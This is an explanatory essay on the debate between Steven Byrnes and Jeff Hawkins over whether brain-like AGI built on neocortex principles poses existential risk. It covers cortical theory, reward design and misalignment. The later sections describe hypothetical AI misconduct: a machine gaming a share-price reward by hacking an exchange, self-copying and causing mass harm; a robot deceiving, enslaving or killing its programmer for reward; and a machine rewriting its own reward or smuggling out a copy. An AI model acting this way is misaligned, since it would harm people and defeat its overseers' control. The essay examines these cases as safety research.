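# Steven Byrnes and Jeff Hawkins on whether brain-like AI threatens humanity

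## The book, the review and the theory of the brain they share

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned neuroscientist, published *A Thousand Brains: A New Theory of Intelligence* with Basic Books in March 2021. In it, he sets out a theory of how the human brain produces intelligence and predicts that engineers will build machines on the same principles. He also argues that these machines will pose no existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), reviewed the book that year on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. He recommended the book and endorsed most of its neuroscience, but rejected its argument about risk.

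Hawkins first became known for his work in handheld computing. He co-founded Palm and Handspring, where he designed the PalmPilot organizer and the Treo, an early smartphone. He founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and the company Numenta in 2005, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, a podcast interview with Hawkins and his colleague Viviane Clay. Numenta studies the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Hawkins's earlier book on the brain, *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee, came out in 2004.

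Hawkins's newer book, *A Thousand Brains*, has three parts, with seven chapters on the brain, four on machine intelligence and five on human intelligence. Byrnes disagrees with chapter 11, "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", which takes up about ten pages. Chapter 13 is called "The Existential Risks of Human Intelligence", and the parallel seems deliberate. Hawkins worries about human survival, but he thinks the danger comes from people, through their false beliefs and, as Kirkus Reviews (2020) summarized it, a running battle between the neocortex and the older parts of the brain.

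Byrnes trained as a physicist. According to the Foresight Institute's *People / Steven Byrnes* page, he took his PhD at UC Berkeley and worked in academia and industry before turning to AI safety. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the flexible understanding and problem-solving ability of a human. He pursued that interest first as a hobby and then as a job.

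Hawkins argues that a machine modelled on the neocortex will be safe because the neocortex, like a map, only represents the world and has no goals of its own. Byrnes agrees that goals come from outside the neocortex, but replies that people will give useful machines goals anyway and nobody yet knows how to do so safely.

### Two steps to a brain-like machine

Many neuroscientists think, with some reason, that the brain is far too complicated for anyone to copy in the next few centuries. One well-known study distinguished 180 areas in the cerebral cortex, and researchers still publish some 50,000 neuroscience papers a year. Hawkins thinks most of this complexity is irrelevant, and his argument has two steps.

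Hawkins first sets aside what he calls the old brain, which is everything except the neocortex and includes the parts behind hunger, fear and sex drive. He regards the neocortex as "the organ of intelligence", responsible for almost everything people consider intelligent, from vision and language to music and engineering. A crocodile cares for its young and finds its way around without a proper neocortex, so he argues that an animal can lead a complex life using its old brain and still have nothing close to human intelligence. If that is right, engineers who want to build that intelligence don't need to understand the old brain.

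That still leaves the neocortex, which makes up about 70% of the human brain by volume. Hawkins's second step is to attribute its complexity to learning. A psychologist could spend a career studying how the adult neocortex processes the sounds of speech, but engineers don't need to repeat that work if a learning algorithm will build the speech-processing machinery by itself. Byrnes compares this to an artificial neural network, in which a comparatively simple training procedure produces a bewildering variety of internal features that no programmer designed.

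For the second step, Hawkins also relies on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all regions of the neocortex run roughly the same learning algorithm and differ mainly in the data they receive. If each region ran its own algorithm, engineers would have to work out every one separately. The hypothesis comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, and Hawkins offers four pieces of evidence for it.

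One piece of evidence is that the circuits in visual, language and touch regions look remarkably alike under a microscope, even across species. Hawkins concedes that some regions have more of certain cells, and a few have a cell type that others lack. In monkeys and humans, the primary visual cortex has extra machinery that is absent in dogs, cats and rats. But those animals can see too, as he told The Jim Rutt Show, so the machinery cannot be essential to seeing.

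Hawkins also argues from the speed of evolution. The human neocortex did most of its growing within a few million years, which he considers too short for evolution to discover many complex new abilities one by one, but long enough to make more copies of something that already worked. This is a good argument about what changed between our ape-like ancestors and us, but a weaker one for the neocortex being uniform, because the tissue that evolution copied could already have contained several kinds of circuit.

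The other two pieces of evidence concern flexibility. In blind people, the visual cortex processes other information, such as touch or sound, which would be odd if it could process only images. People also program computers and make ice cream, although they cannot have evolved a circuit for either. Both facts suggest that the neocortex has a general-purpose ability to learn. A single algorithm explains them neatly, though a handful of related ones might explain them nearly as well.

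Neither man thinks the cortex is literally uniform. When a commenter on one of Byrnes's later posts, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, suggested that only Hawkins believed in the literal version, Byrnes quoted Hawkins granting that regions vary and claiming only "a huge amount of commonality". Byrnes himself says that a scientist who understood one cortical area really well would be well on the way to understanding any other. He likens the remaining differences to the settings and wiring plan of an artificial network, which can vary from place to place while the learning procedure stays the same. He also has his own argument for a common algorithm, based on the smooth gradations anatomists find between three-layer and six-layer cortex. Two unrelated algorithms would not blend like that, he argues, because there is no useful halfway point between, say, a program that sorts lists and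 one that solves logic puzzles.

Most of this was already in *On Intelligence*. The 2021 book adds a proposal about what the common algorithm does. Hawkins divides the neocortex into about 150,000 columns, each roughly the size of a grain of rice and each with input from one small patch of the senses, such as a fingertip or a spot on the retina. As a finger moves over a coffee cup, its column tracks the finger's location relative to the cup and builds a model of the whole cup from a series of touches. A reference frame is the coordinate system for those locations, and Hawkins thinks that columns use reference frames for abstract concepts too. Many columns model the same object at once and settle what it is by a kind of vote. The dispute about risk does not depend on this material, and Byrnes skipped it in his review, except to note that Hawkins has a framework but not yet an algorithm that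 anyone could code.

### What Byrnes corrects

Byrnes expected the contrast between old brain and new brain to drive neuroscientists "nuts". The labels go back to the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. According to this theory, the brain evolved in three layers, first a reptilian one, then a "limbic system" for the emotions, and then the neocortex. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, a 2022 post last revised in January 2026. Half a billion years ago, the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers.

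Birds and reptiles, including crocodiles, have a structure called the pallium that is closely related to the mammalian neocortex, which undermines Hawkins's crocodile example. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence between animals with the same number of neurons. The neurons are arranged differently in birds, but Byrnes argues that an algorithm is defined by the types of neuron and their connections, not their layout.

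The neocortex also doesn't work alone. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus, which Hawkins counts as part of the old brain, all contribute to human thought, so a copy of the neocortex alone would leave out some of what produces it. The thalamus and cerebellum also expanded during human evolution.

Byrnes nonetheless judges Hawkins "correct in spirit". He keeps the two-part picture but draws the boundary according to whether a part of the brain learns from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are of no use to the animal at first, like those of a neural network with random settings, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The genome still specifies the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring, so such a part is not a blank slate. Byrnes calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest, mainly the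 hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem.

| Part of the brain | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | New brain | Learning Subsystem |
| Hippocampus, amygdala, striatum, cerebellum | Old brain | Learning Subsystem |
| Thalamus | Old brain | Mixed, but largely a partner in the cortex's learning algorithm |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem | Old brain | Steering Subsystem |

Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex (including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala) and the striatum together account for about 80%, and the cerebellum for about another 10%. His earlier estimate was 96%, but he lowered it in 2024 when he removed the thalamus and pallidum from his list of its parts to avoid claiming too much.

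The Steering Subsystem holds innate reactions and drives, and it sends the learning parts reward signals, which strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them. Byrnes uses this to explain why a human cortex and a squirrel cortex learn such different things with similar algorithms. A human brainstem might send a reward for high social status, and a squirrel's for burying nuts in autumn. The division also explains some apparent duplication. Mammals process images both in the visual cortex and in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, and in mice a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the animal run. The cortex could not provide that detector because its neurons acquire their meanings through learning, so the genome cannot specify in advance which ones will represent a bird.

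Some independent data fit this picture. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by the genes they express. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contain enormous numbers of neurons, but mostly of the same few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons and far more types, as one would expect of a collection of special-purpose circuits. The atlases are strong evidence about cells but only indirect evidence about what the cells compute. The interpretation is also less independent than the data, because Chen and Macosko adopt Byrnes's division and thank him for inspiring it and for help with the writing.

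Learning from scratch remains contested. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that the cortex comes with innate specialized modules. The commenter who raised literal uniformity also made a more awkward objection, that neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to the orientation of lines even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut from the start. Byrnes allows in the same post that learning can begin in the womb, perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. That may answer the objection, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test on newborns.

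Byrnes himself pointed out a larger gap in the theory in 2021. People care whether others like them. The cortex can represent a person's popularity, but if it is a generic learning algorithm, nothing in it makes unpopularity hurt. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which can make things hurt, don't represent popularity. Byrnes found no explanation, in Hawkins's book or anywhere else, of how the brain links the concept to the pain.

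### Whether people could understand the algorithm

Even a single algorithm might be too intricate for anyone to work out, in which case brain-like AGI would be a long way off. A reader of the review asked what reason there was to think otherwise, and Byrnes gave three.

Byrnes began by arguing that a human can understand the algorithm, because he is human and has a rough idea of how it works. He supposed that Hawkins would say the same. This argument will persuade only those who already think the rough idea is right.

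Byrnes also argued that most of the cortex's processing happens within minicolumns, threads of about 100 neurons that connect mostly to one another, and that it would be strange if 100 neurons ran an algorithm humans could never understand. But he acknowledged that very small systems can be very hard to analyse. For example, he noted that mathematicians had not yet worked out the longest a simple computing machine with just five internal states can run before stopping. He concluded that the argument was not "all that compelling" on its own. Hawkins's account of the anatomy weakens it further. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that a minicolumn does little by itself, and that the working unit is the full column, which has several hundred minicolumns and 50,000 to 100,000 neurons.

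Byrnes put more weight on the range of things people learn. If one algorithm can learn to make sense of a visual scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine, it has to rest on simple and very general regularities, such as that patterns tend to recur and things tend to consist of other things. He cited the language model GPT-3 as support, because a learning procedure that people understand was enough for it to pick up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. This argument is the best of the three, although his first version assumes uniformity. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* he tries to avoid that assumption. He writes that the wiring plan may well be complicated, but that engineers could copy much of it from the neuroscience literature, and that some of it must be dispensable because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

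None of this yields a date, and the two men differ in how firmly they estimate one. Hawkins guessed in an interview before the book came out that the work would take less than 20 years. Byrnes, in the 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but he qualifies the estimate with the word "Shrug" and says it could come earlier or later.

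## Hawkins's map argument and whether intelligence can come without goals

Hawkins thinks that a machine copied from the neocortex would be useful and, by itself, harmless. His main argument for this has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and in the brain the neocortex does this.
2. A model of the world is like a map, and a map wants nothing.
3. Human drives, such as hunger, fear and the wish to survive, come from the old brain.
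4. Engineers can copy the neocortex and leave the old brain out.

Hawkins concludes that intelligent machines will have no wants of their own, and so no reason to turn against people. People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map will not desire to go someplace".

Hawkins defended the argument in a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*. Fridman, an AI researcher, doubted that a machine could model the world deeply and not care whether it survived. Hawkins thought it obviously could. He said the desire to live comes from evolution and has little to do with being smart, since even the hummingbirds in his backyard care about their offspring. In his example, a very intelligent car would learn about roads and its driver's habits without developing a wish to stop driving, but someone would have to tell it what matters in driving.

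When Fridman asked Hawkins about his intuitions, Hawkins rejected the word "intuitions". He thought the people who worry were guessing about something they don't understand, while he was describing a mechanism he understood well enough to build. Fridman replied that engineers also understood how Twitter's recommendation algorithm worked, but not what it would do to society once millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict every use of a technology, but said that some things cannot happen unless somebody makes them happen, just as a computer cannot add a new component to its own processor.

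Hawkins's theory of the cortex gives another reason for caution. If a fairly simple algorithm acquires nearly all its complexity through learning, someone could understand the algorithm perfectly and still know little about what a trained machine has learned. He may well be right that the algorithm contains no wish to survive, but that isn't enough to know how a trained machine will behave.

### Whether thinking comes apart from wanting

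Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host with a doctorate in neuroscience, had challenged Hawkins on AI risk that July in *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), where they also discussed the distinction between reason and emotion. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers could not follow what was happening inside them, leaving countless ways to end up in danger by accident.

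Hawkins answered that the risk is real but not existential, because the machines would have only the parts of a brain that people gave them. Engineers could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, he said, "But we don't do that." This did not reassure the blogger, because Hawkins was relying on a norm that people could stop following. His answer also doesn't address Harris's point about speed. Even well-meaning engineers could fail to understand what they had built.

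A more direct objection to the map argument is that thinking and wanting may not be cleanly separable, in which case engineers could not leave out the old brain and keep the intelligence. A LessWrong reader raised this doubt in a comment on Byrnes's review. Byrnes had admitted that he could not explain how a generic learning algorithm comes to care about popularity, and the reader suggested that this might be a reason to reject the idea that separate modules handle thinking and motivation. Another comment outlined how thinking and motivation might develop together. In this account, the old brain detects simple events such as smiles, glares and shouts, and the cortex gradually links its more complicated models to them, until a person can feel romantic jealousy or plan for a college degree.

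Byrnes liked the sketch, and replied to the doubt by distinguishing learned wants from the calculation of reward. In his account, when someone badly wants to get out of debt, the cortex stores what "getting out of debt" means and the striatum, a structure beneath it, stores the fact that this is desirable. The two are so closely connected that the person has a single thought. But a system that learns everything from scratch has no initial reason to prefer making friends to being attacked by lions, so Byrnes thinks innate circuits must calculate the reward.

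This preserves a less tidy version of Hawkins's premise. Both structures in the debt example belong to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem, so a machine's learned wants would sit beside its model of the world. Engineers presumably could not remove those wants just by unplugging the part that calculates reward.

There is better evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on any particular set of human drives. Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and make elaborate plans. They can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but the answers don't motivate them. He also cites people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient, SM, who has no amygdala and almost no negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely.

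But all of them have some drives, and Byrnes doubts that a machine could have none. He expects it to need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to human speech and activity. Without such drives, it might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Curiosity could become unnecessary later, once the machine had learned that seeking information helps with whatever else it is doing.

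Hawkins's own theory also suggests that a brain-like machine needs some kind of motive. He told Fridman that the brain learns its model through movement, such as walking through a new house or twisting a bottle cap. Something has to choose those movements. Curiosity is a mild motive and need not be dangerous. Still, a brain-like machine has to explore to build its own model, unlike a printed map, which is based on a surveyor's work.

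Another drawback of leaving out the old brain is that the machine would have no reluctance to harm people, even though it would also feel no malice towards them. Hawkins tends to associate the old brain with greed and aggression, but he acknowledged to Fridman that evolution also makes people love one another and care for their children. Byrnes likewise traces sympathy, guilt and the sense of fairness to innate drives.

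Hawkins does not always keep to his premise. In chapter 10 of his book, he writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". But in chapter 16, he treats "we" as the neocortex's model of ourselves, trapped in a body largely controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". We can imagine a better future, but the old brain could ruin it. Byrnes objects that a model with no goals would not aspire to a better future or plot against the brainstem. He suspects that Hawkins attributes the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to unravel the secrets of the universe, to the cortex, and attributes hunger and sex drive to the brainstem. Byrnes thinks they all come ultimately from the brainstem and hypothalamus. He told a LessWrong reader that, as far as the algorithm goes, an urge to eat candy is the same kind of thing as an urge to be someone children look up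 to.

The contradiction does not refute the map argument, which depends only on the chapter 10 version. But the contradiction shows how easily even Hawkins can let motives into his account of pure intelligence.

### A cortex by itself "was never the plan"

Byrnes accepts that a cortex with nothing attached to it would be like a map on a table. He thinks the argument fails because nobody wants to build only a cortex. Hawkins hopes that intelligent machines will build habitats on Mars, and robots that do this need goals. He writes that we would not want to send robotic construction workers there only to find them lying around in the sunlight all day.

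In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes retells the argument in a way he admits may be "a bit mean". In his retelling, Hawkins says that the cortex has no goals, that the troublesome drives come from elsewhere, and that he is copying only the cortex, so there is no reason to worry. Hawkins then mentions, as if it were unrelated, that future machines will also have a part that steers them, which he doesn't think about much. "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" Byrnes replies. The whole machine needs to be safe, and that depends on the part that steers it.

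This seems logically right. A machine can have goals even though the copy of the neocortex inside it has none, just as a car can have a destination even though its engine has none.

The retelling is a little unfair in one respect. Hawkins told Fridman that an intelligent machine needs goals, a physical or virtual body, and some idea of what it should not do, and he called adding these a very interesting problem. But he doesn't think the problem poses an existential risk. His reasons concern safety features and people's power to stop a machine, and the map argument doesn't support them.

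Hawkins's map argument works much better against the belief that any sufficiently intelligent system will spontaneously start wanting to live or to dominate. Hawkins told The Jim Rutt Show that many people believe this, and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an extreme case. The book is an odd example, because it argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which is close to Hawkins's own premise. Byrnes doesn't hold the belief either. He worries about the goals people will install on purpose, and about what pursuing them will lead a machine to do.

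### Building only the map

A LessWrong reader commenting on the review suggested that Hawkins's conclusion might still hold if people built only the map. The reader asked whether a cortex-like system that could learn without a Judge, the part that rates its plans as good or bad, would be the perfect tool AI, one that answers questions or predicts but pursues no goals of its own. The reader cautioned that learning might produce a goal-seeking process inside the system that nobody had designed.

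A user called gmirey thought Hawkins might have something like this in mind. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review* (2021), a thread Byrnes started on the forum of Hawkins's company, Numenta, gmirey imagined a slice of artificial cortex that predicts whether it will rain next month. The person asking would stand in for the basal ganglia, the structures beneath the cortex that help select among competing thoughts and actions. Another member, Paul_Lamb, objected that giving an answer is itself an action, so some drive has to select it. gmirey replied that people could read the prediction directly from the slice's activity, as they already did with Numenta's software, so the slice would not have to select an action.

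That is a good answer for a weather forecast. Byrnes had been excited about much the same idea a couple of years earlier, but lost his enthusiasm after a month or two of work on it, partly because he had come to think its safety guarantees were weaker than he first believed, even given assumptions about how the system works inside.

Byrnes also doubted that people would settle for AI without goals. "We want our robots! We want our post-work utopia!" he wrote in the Numenta thread. He thought people would give them up only if someone proved with mathematical certainty that machines with goals would cause a catastrophe. Hawkins's hopes for Mars suggest that Byrnes is right that people want such machines.

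Byrnes put more weight on a third reason, that a system without reward would not be competent enough. He pictures the cortex as a collection of small predictive models, which gain influence when they predict correctly. But some predictions make themselves true. If the prediction "I will move my arm" is wired to the arm, it comes true every time, so accuracy can't be used to choose whether to move the arm, though reward can.

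Byrnes thinks the same applies to thoughts. Someone with a hard problem has to learn when to break it down, when to brainstorm and when to give up on a dead end, and a prediction like "I will now try a simpler case" is also self-fulfilling. Prediction alone may be enough to produce answers that jump to mind, which is how he described GPT-3's answers. For harder questions he expected a machine to need reward, though he did not want to discourage others from looking for a way around it.

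Language models have since provided a partial test of this claim. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned mainly by predicting text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding correct final answers. One version, R1-Zero, saw no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. During training, it began to write longer solutions, recheck its steps and try other approaches when one failed. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. These results are close to what we would expect from Byrnes's argument.

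Yue and colleagues credited reinforcement learning with less in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. Reinforcement learning had apparently made good lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. The result may depend on how long a model is trained, because Liu and colleagues found in *ProRL* (2025) that a model given longer reinforcement learning could solve some problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts.

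The finding by Yue and colleagues is evidence against a strong reading of Byrnes, that a pure predictor cannot think through hard problems at all. It is weaker evidence against the claim that reward is needed to think through them reliably. A system that finds the right answer once in 200 attempts is useful only if someone can recognise that answer.

Language models are also an imperfect comparison for a brain-like machine. They learn from human text full of worked solutions, false starts and corrections, so they can imitate habits of thought that human motivation helped to form. A cortical slice that learned from cameras and touch sensors would have no such examples to imitate, and may need reward more. But these experiments rewarded correct answers, and a machine could learn to reason that way without acquiring goals beyond the answer. So if Byrnes is right that reward is necessary, that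 rules out a tool AI trained purely on prediction, but perhaps not every tool AI.

gmirey gave some ground on reward and proposed in the same thread that people supply it. Human controllers would connect directly to the artificial cortex and judge its thoughts, as the basal ganglia do in a brain. A board of them would limit the damage any one person could do. For times when the controllers were asleep or too slow, the machine would consult a database of activity patterns marked good or bad, which they could revise at will. Paul_Lamb suspected that the brain's own connection is too tight for anyone to design a usable interface.

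The database looks like the weak point. If the cortex thinks much faster than its controllers, it will rely mostly on the stored judgements, and the machine will then have the automated motivation system that the proposal was meant to avoid. People could still correct it, which is an advantage, but only if they could tell what the patterns meant.

### What Hawkins is building now

Hawkins now pursues his ideas through the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that Viviane Clay directs. Its open-source software, Monty, consists of learning modules, each modelled on a cortical column, and sensor modules that convert data from cameras or touch sensors into a common format. Monty learns an object, such as a cup, by moving a sensor over it, and can then recognise it from new viewpoints. Learning an object with a camera takes 14 views.

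When Hawkins and Clay spoke to The Jim Rutt Show in early 2025, the team had about seven people and Monty did little beyond sensing. The team was trying to get it to manipulate objects, and Clay suggested that an early use might be guiding an untrained person through an ultrasound scan. In December 2025 Hawkins set out the goals for the following year in a six-minute talk, the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025). He wanted a larger community, a platform and more capabilities. The published outline has no item on risk, which may mean little in so short a talk.

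Clay has also used the map analogy. In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a religion scholar posting as markellingsen asked whether the project's machines would be amoral. Clay answered that this sounded to her like asking whether a map has ethics, and that what people do with Monty's models is up to them.

She does take misuse seriously. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, she argues that nobody can keep a powerful technology from malicious people for long, so it is safer to let everyone inspect the code and develop defences. She also wants to prevent a few companies from controlling it, and says that Monty's conclusions are easier to trace than those of deep learning. A forum member called ash replied that people had made the same case for earlier AI tools, which then mostly served criminals and the best-resourced companies.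 In ash's view, robots would be worse because hardly anyone owns factories and supply chains. Neither addressed Byrnes's worry that a machine might pursue a goal its owner never intended.

Hawkins's view of the risk has hardly changed. In 2021 he told Fridman that he was worried about AI, especially about people misusing it and about anything that could replicate itself, but did not expect an intelligent machine to develop goals of its own. In 2025 he repeated the map argument to Rutt. He added that someone has to give the machine its goals and that people must be careful in doing so, but said it was nonsense to think such machines could get out of control and take over.

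## How a machine would be given goals, and how that can go wrong

Hawkins and Byrnes agree that people will have to give a brain-like machine its goals. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins suggests how this might work by imagining a conversation inside a hungry person's head. The old brain asks for food. The neocortex replies that it knows two places that had food before, one along a river and the other across an open field where tigers live. It reports this calmly, with no preference of its own. But the old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases stress hormones and other chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the idea.

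Byrnes calls this a good start and turns it into a design for a machine. A learning part modelled on the neocortex proposes plans, and a second part, the Judge, rates them as good or bad. The machine carries out the plans rated good. Hawkins doesn't say what program should go in the Judge, and Byrnes's review is mostly about how hard that program is to write.

### What the Judge has to do

Byrnes argues that the Judge should not itself be an intelligent machine that understands the world. Such a machine would need motives of its own, so its designers would again face the problem of how to give a machine motives. He therefore assumes that the Judge will be a fairly simple program that people write by hand.

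A simple Judge would struggle with almost any real project. Suppose a robot has to build infrastructure for a Mars colony. The colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The robot has to brainstorm, and the Judge has to favour the promising ideas without any concept of a lubricant.

Byrnes proposes that the Judge memorise values for patterns of activity in the artificial neocortex, without understanding what they represent. It starts with a high value for the colony. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine making the colony possible, the Judge stores a high value for the oxygen-machine pattern too. It then does the same for whatever the oxygen machine requires, and so on. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and each item gets 90% of the value of the item it helps make possible.

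| Pattern in the neocortex | What it helps to bring about | Stored value (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Mars colony | The final goal | 100 |
| Oxygen machine | Mars colony | 90 |
| Gear | Oxygen machine | 81 |
| Lubricant | Gear | 73 |
| Lying in the sunlight | Nothing the Judge values | 0 |

With these values in place, the robot can work on the lubricant without constantly reviewing why it wants one. Byrnes thinks the human brain does much the same when the striatum marks getting out of debt as desirable, though he later decided that other brain structures are also involved.

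Engineers can already pass values backwards with a standard method called temporal-difference learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its estimate of how good one situation is towards its estimate for the next. They don't have a way to produce the 100 at the top of the table, because a simple program cannot recognise a Mars colony, let alone distinguish the colony people want from something that resembles it. Byrnes writes "I don't know!" when he reaches the question of how the Judge knows that the colony is good.

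### When the rule is wrong

Byrnes defines outer misalignment as a mismatch between the rule in the Judge and what the designers want. He imagines putting a machine in charge of a company. The shareholders sue, insisting that the Judge treat a higher share price as good, a lower one as bad, and nothing else as relevant. He reluctantly agrees, and for a while the machine makes good business decisions.

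Over a year or two, it also learns to hack the stock exchange and set its share price to infinity. To stop anyone from restoring the exchange's computers, it copies itself around the internet and hires freelancers who unknowingly help make a pandemic virus. It also breaks into military robots to hunt down the survivors.

The story depends on several assumptions, including that the machine could do all this and that nobody would stop it. The beginning is much easier to believe, because AI systems often satisfy the letter of a rule in ways their designers didn't want. In one well-known case, an AI playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race.

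Byrnes agrees with readers who would object that share price is an obviously foolish goal, but he asks what the goal should be instead and how to write it as code. Any simple rule will only approximate what people want, and a capable machine will find where the approximation fails. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives a more modest example. In practice, a sensible-sounding rule that penalises a machine for lying is the same as one that penalises it for getting caught lying, because the penalty can only apply when something detects the lie.

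### When the machine's values depart from the rule

A correct rule would not be enough, because the machine chooses plans by their stored values, before the Judge has any results to evaluate. Those values are predicted from past experience, so they may be badly wrong for a plan unlike any the machine has tried. The review calls this inner misalignment. The Judge can usually correct the values afterwards, but Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that this is too late if the plan was to smuggle out a copy of the machine or rewrite the rule.

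In his review, Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as his example of inner misalignment. *A Thousand Brains* has a subsection called "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain", and Hawkins supports doing this. If the old brain is the Judge, Hawkins is a system that has learned to work against its own Judge. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan this gleefully and yet be baffled that anything might go wrong with a machine built the same way.

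Most readers will sympathise with Hawkins here, which makes the danger harder to see, but Byrnes's later example is clearer. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though taking it would produce a strong reward in the brain. Some alcoholics in effect edit their own reward by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. It is good that people can do this, but the designer of a machine would not want it to edit the reward that was supposed to keep it on task.

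If Hawkins replied that the neocortex is wiser than the old brain, he would again be giving the neocortex goals of its own. In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* (2026), Byrnes adds evidence that even the desire for justice can be traced to the hypothalamus and brainstem. If programmers always set the reward to zero in MuZero, a game-playing AI, it will act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociability, and others for aggression.

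MuZero is good evidence that a planner needs some source of value. The rodent findings involve simpler behaviour than a concern for justice, so they leave more room for doubt about people. Either way, the practical lesson for a designer is that a machine can have drives its makers chose and still learn a goal that conflicts with those drives.

### Proposals for a better Judge

A LessWrong reader doubted that the Judge had to be a simple handwritten program. The reader expected a complicated neural network that had learned to recognise patterns and would not need motives of its own. Byrnes replied that he was open to this and had kept the review simple for newcomers. He added that the Judge could even be a tower of AGIs, each steering the next, though he didn't know what would go at the bottom. He also didn't know how to train a neural network for the role, and asked whether people should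 show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it.

The reader seems to be right that a Judge can be sophisticated without having goals. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed out that AI companies already use one language model to interpret written principles and produce the reward for training another. Such a Judge contains far more knowledge about the world than the one in the review. But the machine would still search for plans that the Judge rates highly, and some of those ratings would be mistakes. The Judge would have to be reliable in situations quite unlike its training examples.

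In his Numenta forum thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, Byrnes asked members to imagine programming an AGI for the FBI to hunt down rogue machines. He asked what code would make it follow the bureau's orders in letter and spirit. One member, dmac, first suggested rewarding it for each rogue machine it caught, then admitted that this had the same flaw as the share price. dmac instead favored using many overlapping rules, as animals do. For example, a machine running a company could lose reward for every lawsuit against it. dmac argued that pornography is less rewarding than sex because it lacks touch, taste, smell and interaction, so an animal with several kinds of reward is harder to fool.

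More rules would probably help, but dmac's example also shows their limit, since people use pornography anyway. A penalty for lawsuits discourages harm only when the victims can sue. dmac also imagined a robot rewarded for pleasing its owner. Byrnes agreed that doing whatever the owner wants would be a good goal, perhaps even a completely safe one, but said nobody knew how to install it. Another member suggested starting with networks that recognise human emotions.

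Owners might instead deliver the reward themselves. Byrnes considered a remote control with "good" and "bad" buttons, and saw three things the robot might come to like:

- If it likes the programmer approving of its behaviour and pressing the button, it may deceive the programmer when it expects to get away with it.
- If it likes the programmer pressing the button, it may enslave the programmer and force more presses.
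- If it likes the button going down, it may kill the programmer and press the button itself.

The same button presses could produce any of these, or a mixture, and Byrnes didn't know how to predict which. He thought the button was promising only if people could look inside the machine and reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason. That would take a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems.

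He has since warned against relying on that breakthrough. In the 2026 revision of his series, he writes that some of what a brain-like machine learns may be as hard to describe as a charismatic salesperson's instincts. There would be millions of such items to check, and they would keep changing as the machine learned. A company that kept pausing its machine to inspect it could lose to a less careful rival. Byrnes still thinks interpretability could be part of a solution.

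A forum member remarked that such a robot would need careful parenting. In his revision, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Parents often shape a child's behaviour at home, then see it change after the child has spent years in a distant city. A brain-like machine would also keep learning after its release, so he expects its built-in rewards and the real world to matter more in the long run than its upbringing.

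Byrnes is more hopeful about building in human social instincts. When forum members discussed a robot that craves social acceptance, he replied that a machine with the full set of these instincts would presumably behave within the normal human range, which "at least isn't terrible". Engineers might then remove jealousy and strengthen sympathy and caution. But the normal human range includes a good deal of cruelty, and a machine could have far more power than most people.

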